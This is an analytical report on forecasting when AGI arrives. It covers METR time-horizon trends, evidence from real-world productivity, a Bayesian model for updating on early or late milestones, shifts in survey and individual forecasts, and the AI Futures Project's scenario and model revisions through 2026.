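METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, though it found similar exponential trends in several fields. If a field's horizon is 100 times shorter than the one for software but doubles at the same rate, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years at the current pace. AI would then reach a one-year horizon in software in October 2028 and in the lagging field around the autumn of 2030. A forecaster who defines AGI by nearly all cognitive tasks should therefore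 focus more on the lagging fields.

One option for the ECI is to put people on the same scale. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human scores to a similar index, so a forecaster can estimate when AI passes each human level. However, it leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy. If AI does badly on those, the omission makes AI look closer to human level than it is. Also, passing a human level would show only that AI had matched the people in the index on the benchmarks it includes.

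### From tests to real work

A horizon measured on tidy, automatically scored tasks may be much longer than the horizon in ordinary work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the software changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software fixes, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

METR tested the effect of AI on real work in a 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers chose 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

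That result is now old, and METR has struggled to replace it. In February 2026 it reported on a follow-up in which AI appeared to save returning developers 18% of their time and new recruits 4%, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. Many developers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the true savings were probably larger. Task times are also hard to measure when developers run several AI agents at once. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of agents' transcripts as another approach.

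In November METR piloted a study design in which nobody has to give up AI (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, then asked them all to spend eight hours making the same script run faster. This design measures how much a newer model helps compared with an older one, but not how much AI helps compared with having none.

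OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks work that the company's researchers hand to AI agents. The table shows the share of tasks the agents finished without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

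Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models.

We can get a rough horizon for this work by fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the table. If we treat the two ranges as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, and about the same as GPT-5's horizon on METR's older tasks in August 2025. By this estimate, the horizon on real research work at OpenAI was a little over a year behind the horizon on METR's tests.

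The horizon in the OpenAI data also doubled more slowly, about once every five months. Extending that trend puts a one-month horizon in May 2029 instead of September 2027. This estimate is fragile because each curve is based on only two points, and OpenAI estimated how long people would need instead of timing them. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they gave them harder tasks as the agents improved, the figures understate the progress.

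In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a much larger gap at 80% reliability. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from ECI scores and compared them with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is growing. The curves fitted above suggest the same, since their 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, though both figures are far outside the range of the data.

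However, an 80% horizon may be a poor measure of messy work. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible as written, perhaps because the agent lacked access to a file, no AI could reach 80% at any task length. Naam's post answers an objection about impossible tasks, among others. The 50% comparison is less sensitive to this problem and still shows a twelvefold gap, so a forecaster should not treat METR's horizon as the length of jobs that AI can take over at work.

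### Why measurement is getting harder

METR's first difficulty is that most of the tasks behind its original horizons took people eight hours or less, so they cannot distinguish between models that succeed at nearly all of them. Timing three people on a one-month task would take about 500 hours of skilled work. METR has fewer long tasks than short ones and more often has to estimate how long the long ones take, so the best models' horizons depend on its weakest data.

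Longer work is also harder to score automatically. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. The November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, and that AI was worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These skills may matter a great deal for automating AI research, but forecasters do not yet have a scale for them that could be extrapolated over years.

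Some of the most relevant evidence is also confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside forecasters cannot check which one fits best.

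## From early or late milestones to a new AGI date

A forecaster who has measured how early or late AI reached a set of milestones must then decide how far to move the AGI date. The worked example at the start of this report allowed only two paces of progress, on schedule and double speed. A slightly richer model lets the pace take any value. Its numbers are invented, only to illustrate the arithmetic.

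### A common speed factor

For each milestone, divide the time it took by the time experts expected and take the natural logarithm. A milestone that arrives on time scores 0, one that takes half the expected time scores −0.69, and one that takes twice as long scores +0.69. The model splits each score into two parts:

ln(actual time / expected time) = c + e

Here *c* is the speed factor common to all the milestones, and *e* is an error specific to one milestone. Before any results come in, both follow bell curves centered on zero. The common factor has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the forecaster gives about a two-thirds chance that AI as a whole moves within a factor of 1.5 of the expected pace. Each milestone's own error has a standard deviation of 0.8, which corresponds to a factor of 2.2.

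AGI gets the same treatment. Experts put it 45 years away, and the logarithm of its actual time over 45 years is *c* plus an error of its own. Milestones reveal nothing about AGI's own error, so they can move its median only by changing the estimate of *c*. After *n* milestones with an average score of *r*, the best estimate is

c = r × 0.16n / (0.16n + 0.64)

where 0.16 and 0.64 are the squares of the two spreads.

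If AI reaches three milestones in half the expected time, *r* is −0.69 and the fraction is 0.48/1.12, or 43%. The forecaster attributes 43% of the surprise to the common pace and the rest to the three milestones themselves. That makes *c* about −0.30, so the new wait for AGI is 45 × e^(−0.30), or about 33 years. Halving the original 45-year wait would give 22 or 23 years.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

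| Assumption | Estimate of *c* | New median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate milestones, each in half the time | −0.693 × 0.48/1.12 = −0.297 | 45 × e^(−0.297) ≈ 33 years |
| The three are so alike that they count as one | −0.693 × 0.16/0.80 = −0.139 | 45 × e^(−0.139) ≈ 39 years |
| AGI responds to only 0.3 of the common factor | −0.297, as in the first row | 45 × e^(−0.3 × 0.297) ≈ 41 years |
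| Two more milestones are unmet at 1.5 times their expected time | −0.254 × 0.80/1.44 = −0.141, or higher | at least 45 × e^(−0.141) ≈ 39 years |
| The two spreads are swapped | −0.693 × 1.92/2.08 = −0.640 | 45 × e^(−0.640) ≈ 24 years |

All these waits run from the day the experts answered. If the milestones took three years to arrive, 30 of the 33 years remain.

The second row assumes the milestones are similar, so one chatbot passing three language tests counts as one surprise rather than three. In the third row, the milestones are as informative about AI's general pace as before, but most of what AGI needs doesn't depend on that pace. If both doubts are justified, the median falls only to about 43 years.

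The result in the fourth row depends on including the milestones AI has missed. The average score of −0.254 comes from three early milestones at −0.693 each and two late ones at +0.405 each, the logarithm of 1.5. But AI has still not reached the two late milestones, so 1.5 is only a minimum for the ratio of their actual to expected times. A fuller calculation, which assumes only that each late milestone takes more than 1.5 times its expected time, gives a median of about 44 years, so two overdue milestones can almost cancel three early ones.

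The last row shows how much the answer depends on the spreads. If milestones mostly arrive early or late together, three early arrivals justify nearly the whole naive cut. The 2016 survey suggests they don't, because by 2023 AI was far ahead of the survey's forecasts in language and far behind them in games. A better model would probably give each field its own speed factor, and the AGI date would then depend heavily on the slowest field.

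A modest change in the median can also come with a proportionally larger change in the probability that AGI arrives soon. If AGI's own error has a spread of 0.8 too, the three early milestones raise the probability that it arrives within ten years of the forecast from about 5% to 8%.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats a milestone's early arrival as a sign of a lasting difference in speed, but it may reflect a one-off gain. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model delivered about six months of progress in three months on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If that had become the normal rate, the remaining wait for AGI would have halved. Over the next two months, however, progress seemed to return to its old rate. The jump probably occurred because Anthropic had trained an unusually large model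 sooner than the trend implied. A single jump of that kind brings AGI forward by about three months, however far away AGI is.

AGI may also need an ability that none of the milestones tests. Patel (2025) thought large companies had not transformed their work with language models because it was hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of the models. He named continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, as something they still lacked. Wiblin's candidates for missing abilities include learning from few examples, coping with very unfamiliar situations and having original insights.

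Accounting for a missing step can make the forecast much later. Suppose the 33-year forecast covers everything AGI needs except one ability, which has the same spread of possible dates but arrives independently. AGI then arrives at the later of the two dates, which has a median of about 53 years.

Forecasters can also be wrong about which steps are necessary. In 2025, many people thought AI agents would not be useful until they could learn continually. Wiblin points out that programmers began handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, although he knew of no progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles.

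The pace may also change, because AI could speed up its own development. Wiblin reports that Claude was writing 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and that each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Writing code is only part of research, so progress may have sped up much less. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR later estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

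Limits on computing power would have the opposite effect. Wiblin expects the AI industry to be using a huge fraction of the world's new chips and memory by 2030, after which it could no longer grow by taking chips from phones, games and other computers. Greenblatt expected growth in computing power to start slowing around 2029. Even if AI replaced a company's researchers, the company would still need chips to run experiments. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands without radically speeding up the company's progress.

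These forces can easily outweigh the milestones. With the 33-year median, if AI moves at the same pace for ten years and the pace then doubles, the remaining 23 years of progress take 11.5 years and AGI arrives after 21.5. If the pace halves instead, the remaining progress takes 46 years and AGI arrives after 56, even though the same three early milestones are consistent with both scenarios.

Finally, governments or companies might deliberately slow AI down. Many forecasts exclude this possibility, including the researchers' HLMI dates and the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast, but it is no longer remote. Wiblin reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis want the world to be able to coordinate a pause, and that more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for the tools to manage the pace of development.

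Early milestones could make a slowdown more likely by alarming people. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 10% likely. The overall chance is 56%. AI then reaches several milestones early. The forecaster raises the no-slowdown chance to 70%, but now thinks a slowdown is 40% likely, so the overall chance falls to 50%. Faster progress has moved the forecast AGI date later, which cannot happen in the simple model.

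### How far survey groups have moved

The largest shift to a later date came from the researchers who answered both the 2016 and 2019 surveys. Their median for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives the average gap between the two surveys as 3.35 years, so the remaining wait would have shrunk from about 46 years to 43 if the median had stayed at 2062, but it grew to 57. Meanwhile, researchers in the main 2019 sample brought forward their dates for most of the nearer milestones.

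The change was not statistically significant, and only 84 of the 352 original respondents replied. In the much larger main samples, analysed in the same way, the forecast moved from 2058 to 2060. Even that small change is hard to interpret, because the 2019 definition of HLMI was easier to meet and should have produced an earlier date.

The move from 2022 to 2023 was much larger and went the other way. HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 and the full automation of labour from 2164 to 2116. The two revisions look very different, but in proportion they are almost the same:

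- HLMI: a wait of 37 years from 2023 became 24, a cut of 35%
- full automation: a wait of 141 years became 93, a cut of 34%

A common speed factor would produce this result, since it multiplies every wait by the same amount. It could be a coincidence, because different people answered the two questions and both estimates are noisy. But Grace and colleagues found clear signs of a real shift. The fall in the wait for full automation was statistically significant among the respondents they tested. For HLMI, even the question format that produces later dates gave a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

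The forecast time until AI could do individual tasks did not shrink in the same proportion. A 35% cut would have brought a task ten years away forward by three and a half years, but the average task moved forward by only one year. Either the researchers moved HLMI too far or the tasks too little. The second seems more likely, because AI has since solved many benchmarks and mathematical problems ahead of forecasts.

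We can roughly check the size of the HLMI move against the evidence that arrived between the two surveys. ChatGPT reached five milestones about three months after the 2022 survey closed. Respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. The five milestones' average score in the model is about −3.2. If they count as one, because a single chatbot reached them all, *c* is −0.64 and the 37-year wait for HLMI falls to about 20 years, or roughly 2042, which is close to the researchers' answer of 2047. If the five were independent, the wait would fall to about six years, which almost nobody believed in 2023.

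This check should not be taken too seriously. A score of −3.2 is more than 3.5 times the model's total spread, so either the invented spreads are too narrow or the 2022 respondents had not thought hard about their answers. Three months is also so short that one or two more would noticeably change the logarithm.

Researchers' dates have moved both later and earlier across surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040–2050 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and 2075 for a 90% chance. The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers then gave 2061 for a 50% chance. The 2023 result returned to the range experts had given about a decade earlier, although the surveys used different definitions and asked different people.

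### What LEAP revised in 2026

In spring 2026, LEAP's panellists raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, not their forecasts of when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute reported this revision in June and gave AGI dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. It gave no earlier AGI dates for comparison, so these can only serve as a starting point for tracking later changes.

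Expected impact changed modestly. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer on the ten-level scale, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. The most common answer among superforecasters changed from a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, to a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

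The AGI dates are forecasts of when more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for five years should therefore answer 2040. A similar problem led the institute to correct its report on the three progress scenarios. The definition of AGI is also unclear, because a footnote to the results describes it as beating top human performance on most non-physical work, while the main text requires only the 90th percentile.

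### Individual forecasters

Greenblatt's update of August 2025 is an example of a forecaster responding to a missed milestone. Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, had thought very fast progress was plausible in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, the best model METR had measured, reached a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 was faster than the historical average, but it didn't include the big jump that Greenblatt had thought plausible.

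| AI can fully automate AI research and development | Forecast at the start of 2025 | Forecast in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | about 25% | about 15% |
| By the start of 2033 | about 50% | 45% |

Greenblatt's probability of AGI before 2029 roughly halved, while the probability of AGI before 2033 fell by less than a fifth. In effect, Greenblatt removed ten percentage points from the years before 2029 and moved half of them to the next four years. Adjusting the forecast by a single speed factor would not produce this pattern. The missed milestone mainly counted against one route to early AGI, a sudden jump from training AI by trial and error on programming tasks. Greenblatt thought steady progress in 2025 slightly strengthened the case for continued progress into the 2030s.

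Greenblatt estimated that if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 170 days, then in about four years AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. Greenblatt's median estimate for the gap between that milestone and fully automated research engineering was about two years, and automating the rest of AI research might take another three months to a year and a half. Because of these gaps, full automation would probably not arrive by 2029 even if AI could complete month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which Greenblatt considered about 25% likely.

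One reader asked whether this put too much weight on a single release. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, which would make it weaker evidence of what the company could build. The objection has some merit, because a company's product choices can delay a milestone even when AI progress hasn't slowed.

AI progress since then has mostly been faster than Greenblatt expected. Greenblatt forecast a 50% horizon of two working weeks around the start of 2028, but extending METR's latest trend from 27 hours puts it around May 2027. The August update wasn't necessarily a mistake, since AI had fallen short of the fast scenario, but a year of faster progress can quickly undo an update based on eight months of evidence.

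Wiblin's forecasts for fully automated AI research turned round in just this way. In January 2026 he thought it would be shocking in 2027, imaginable in 2028 and plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July each description had moved forward by about a year, so that 2028 was now plausible. He sorted the evidence by what he had expected:

- Useful agents, revenue, faster research at Anthropic, the jump from Mythos and cheaper long reasoning than he had feared all pointed to an earlier date.
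- AI's continued weakness at messy work, such as running a café, pointed to a later one.
- A new mathematical result was ambiguous.
- METR's time horizon had doubled every four months, as he expected, so it changed nothing.

The last item is the easiest to get wrong. Even the most impressive result of the year gives a forecaster no reason to move their AGI date earlier if it arrives when they expected it. Someone who had expected the horizon to stall should have updated on the same result, and Wiblin says the right revision depends on what each person had predicted.

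The heads of Google DeepMind have given shorter and less detailed forecasts. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, a Chinese news report (澎湃新闻, 2026), tracks his statements through 2026. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take a year, and in October he said two to three years.

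Part of that change comes from time passing. The middle of the range fell by 18 months, from four years in June to two and a half in October, but four months had passed between the two forecasts. The forecast date therefore moved 14 months earlier, from about June 2030 to April 2029. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that other outlets report different figures for earlier in the year, so the size of the revision is disputed.

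It is also unclear which results persuaded him. 澎湃新闻 links the change partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs. It says the company's software is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drugs bind to proteins in the hardest cases. The software is specialised, so on its own it would be weak evidence about AGI.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, forecasts a lower threshold called "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He expected full AGI, which could, for example, develop new scientific theories, three to six years after that. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before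 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%.

If both statements have the same deadline, the odds have nearly doubled, from 1 to about 1.9. But "by 2028" can include 2028 itself, in which case Legg has also brought the deadline forward by a year.

The table shows where these forecasts stood at the beginning of December 2026.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
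| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | roughly 40% by 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | roughly 40% by 2047 |
| Wiblin | July 2026 | AI research fully automated | plausible in 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | A system with all human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | provisionally 65% before 2028 |

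The LEAP figures here include the panel's 20% chance that the event will not happen this century. The forecasts in the lower half of the table come from people who work on AGI or follow it closely, and are about two decades earlier than the rest. Some of these forecasts are for easier events, and company leaders benefit from excitement about AI. Kanchwala says that Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreeing on a number does not prove it right.

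### When revisions keep going the same way

A forecast should equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts that might replace it, so forecasters should not expect their next revision to be up or down on average. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, but thinks next year's evidence has a 75% chance of raising this to 60% and a 25% chance of lowering it to 20%. The weighted average is 50%, so they should say 50% today.

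This rule applies to the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed year. Median dates behave slightly differently and normally drift slowly later, because each year without AGI rules out the earliest possibilities. In the model above, if ten years pass without AGI and forecasters learn nothing else, the median moves from 45 years after the original forecast to about 47.

Some forecasts drift much faster than that. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that Amodei predicted something like AGI in two to three years, then gave the same wait 20 months later, which moved his predicted date 20 months later too. The comment compares this with Elon Musk, who kept saying that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. A forecaster who does this is probably repeating a number that sounds right, though they could be learning every year that AI is behind schedule.

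A forecast with a fixed date can't be quietly moved. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 statement to the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. We will soon know whether that forecast was right.

A run of revisions in one direction may suggest that a forecaster is updating too slowly, but it proves little by itself. If each revision is equally likely to go either way, four in a row will go the same way one time in eight, and so many people publish AGI dates that some will have such a run by chance. A good forecaster can also produce a run. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030 and it arrives by then, their forecast has to climb from 20% to 100%. To tell good forecasting from slow updating,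 we would need to see whether the same forecaster errs in the same direction on many unrelated questions.

Todd's early forecasts come close to providing such evidence, because they predicted slower progress than occurred on several measures at once. But these errors came largely from underestimating one trend. He had corrected this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts then became more accurate.

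Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved both later and earlier. The survey medians moved later, stayed still for six years, then moved earlier. Greenblatt and many others moved their forecasts later in 2025, and most of the forecasters Wiblin follows moved theirs earlier in 2026. Over those two years, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose fairly steadily. Wiblin remarks that the public saw GPT-5 as a flop even though it was on the existing trend. When forecasts move back and forth while capabilities improve steadily, people are probably reacting too strongly to single releases.

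The slow-moving panels may have the opposite problem. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, as it did before 2024, the 1.4 doublings needed to reach eight hours would take only until early 2027.

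A panellist who accepts that trend already expects the milestone to arrive early, and should update their forecast before METR announces it. If a milestone expected in about four years takes ten months, the model's estimate of *c* is about −0.3. Applying this in full to the experts' median of 2050 would move the AGI forecast to about 2043. If AGI responds to only 0.3 of the common factor, the forecast would move to about 2048.

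## Scenario tracking and staged models: AI 2027 and its updates

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts four times between December 2025 and November 2026 and published much of the arithmetic. Its posts show how a forecaster can use observed progress to revise a forecast date, and how much judgement each revision involves.

The project tracks progress against *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineers can, much faster and more cheaply. By the end of that year its AI is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their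 median dates were somewhat later.

### Stretching the rest of the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo describe a method in which a forecaster writes a detailed, dated account of how the future will go, then later checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving compared with the account and speeds up or slows down the rest of it to match. The method does not apply if events have gone in a different direction altogether.

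The third step produces a pace multiplier, which is observed progress divided by the progress the scenario expected over the same period. A multiplier of 1 means that events are on schedule. The fourth step is a division:

new wait = scenario's wait / pace multiplier

AI 2027 places the superhuman coder 23 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that milestone would take 35.4 months (23 / 0.65) and arrive in March 2028. At 75%, it would take 30.7 months and arrive in late October 2027.

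The authors, however, give mid-2027 as the date for 75%. The AI Futures Project shows the sum in a footnote:

(2027 − 2025.25) × (1 / 0.75) + 2025.25 = 2027.58

That is about the start of August 2027. The figure 2025.25 means the start of April 2025 and 2027 means the start of January, so the calculation uses a wait of 21 months instead of 23. At 75% of the pace, the two extra months take 2.7 months, which accounts for the whole difference. The footnote does not explain the choice of January. The authors were dating the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They consider this slightly easier to reach than a superhuman coder, so they may place it slightly earlier in the scenario.

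Dividing the whole wait by one number assumes that the pace never changes. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the nine months from publication to the end of 2025 cover 5.9 months of the scenario and leave 17.1. The superhuman coder then arrives in March 2028, as before, if progress stays at 65%, or in June 2027 if progress matches the scenario's pace from the start of 2026.

Simply stretching the scenario's timeline turned its 2027 takeoff, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, into one lasting from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected progress to slow because they thought computing power and research staff would grow more slowly, and allowing for this moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

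### How the scenario scored

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions for 2025. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, starting from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
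| Computing power | – | mostly on pace |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | – | behind pace |

A multiplier based on such results can compare the amount of progress or the time it took. SWE-bench scores rose by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 13 in the scenario, a pace of about 0.2. For OpenAI's valuation, comparing dates is easier. The company was worth $300 billion at publication and took about six months to reach $500 billion, compared with two months in the scenario, a pace of about 0.3.

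A multiplier can depend heavily on the baseline, as it does for the time horizon. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulated future in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

The choice of average also matters. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so averaging all 15 makes progress look faster. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging within each category first, because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies have. They settled on about 65%. The next table applies each average to the 23-month wait.

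| Average | Pace | Superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | July 2028 |
| By category, highest result | 66% | February 2028 |
| Mean of all 15 predictions | 75% | October 2027 |
| Median of all 15 predictions | 84% | July 2027 |

The same 15 results therefore support dates a year apart. The preferred rule is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if AI 2027 had specified it when it was published.

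The August 2026 update to AI 2027 put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged. At that pace, a superhuman coder would arrive between May and December 2027. The rise from 65% does not necessarily mean that AI sped up, because the update also dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, where progress had been slow, and some of the old predictions about computing power.

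They were most wrong about how prominent AI would be as a public issue. A survey they used showed no increase, although they thought people were paying much more attention to AI than a year earlier. Public attention has little to do with how fast AI improves, so a forecaster interested only in the date of AGI would do better to leave it out.

Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace was still faster than the authors' forecasts implied. Their model at the time had a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, and Lifland's own median was 2030. At 52% of the scenario's pace, its March 2027 events would occur in December 2028, and at 37% they would occur in mid-2030.

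### The original model

A scenario gives no probabilities, so the AI Futures Project also built a model to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. The project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that one of the model's methods extended METR's time-horizon trend until AI could handle long enough tasks.

The authors preferred their other method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts with the date when AI saturates a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. It then adds the time AI needs to close each gap between doing well on those tasks and doing an engineer's whole job.

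As an invented example, suppose AI saturates the benchmark in June 2026. It then needs six months to learn to work in very large codebases, five to manage without quick feedback and four to become cheap and fast enough. These gaps total 15 months, which puts the forecast at September 2027. If AI speeds up research by an average of 25% during that time, they take 12 months and the forecast moves to June 2027. The model used a range of values for each quantity and produced a distribution of dates.

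Forecasters will predict a date that is too early if they overlook a gap, or too late if they add up the time needed for each gap even when AI closes several at once.

The time-horizon method depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, ten doublings take 45 months. But if the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, even an unlimited number of doublings takes only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. On that curve AI passes every threshold within 45 months, so it hardly matters whether a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one year or a hundred. Forecasters who agree on all the data can therefore get very different dates if they disagree about the later doublings.

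The blogger titotal examined both methods in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection was that the AI 2027 authors' "all things considered" forecast adjusted the results for geopolitics and the economy without further explanation. The authors replied that some of titotal's points had helped them with the model's replacement, which they were already restructuring.

### The AI Futures Model

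The replacement came out in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates progress through a series of stages:

- Automated Coder (AC): AI has automated coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- TED-AI: AI meets the project's definition of AGI.
- Superintelligence, as in the scenario.

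Between AC and SAR, AI has to develop research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

The stages share one measure of progress, effective compute. It combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in software, so a method that needs half as much computing for the same result counts as a doubling. As AI takes over more research, software improves faster, so effective compute grows faster and the next stage arrives sooner.

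The model originally used only the 80% time horizon to estimate when AC would arrive. By August 2026 there were two more methods, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains.

Their favourite uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If *U* is today's uplift and *A* is the uplift at AC, then

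months until AC = doubling time × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. Growth from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. In the next table, only today's uplift changes.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
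| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, from a METR study | spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey in April 2026 | September 2027 |

The threshold of 20 is also a judgement. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post asked how any speed-up could show that a company would be willing to fire all its programmers. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the other 5% at their usual speed, the team would be 20 times as fast, but without people it would finish nothing. To deal with this, the full model represents the share of coding tasks that AI can do and assumes that it eventually reaches 100%. Under that assumption, AC must arrive at some point, and the uplift trend helps to estimate when.

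The third way uses revenue. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the forecasters thought the index was rising by 15 points a year. If reaching AC corresponded to 30 times a company's current revenue, an invented figure, the index would have to rise by about 22 points, which would take 18 months. The real multiple is hard to guess. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters therefore assumed that revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year for several years.

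With Kokotajlo's estimates, all three methods gave similar dates. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, so the agreement made him somewhat more confident. It is still weak evidence, because one person chose all the inputs, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. The three measures also rise together whenever a better coding model comes out, so they can easily be wrong together.

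### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The table follows the two authors who have forecast throughout.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| Around the time of *AI 2027* | 2027 | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| Turn of 2025–26 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

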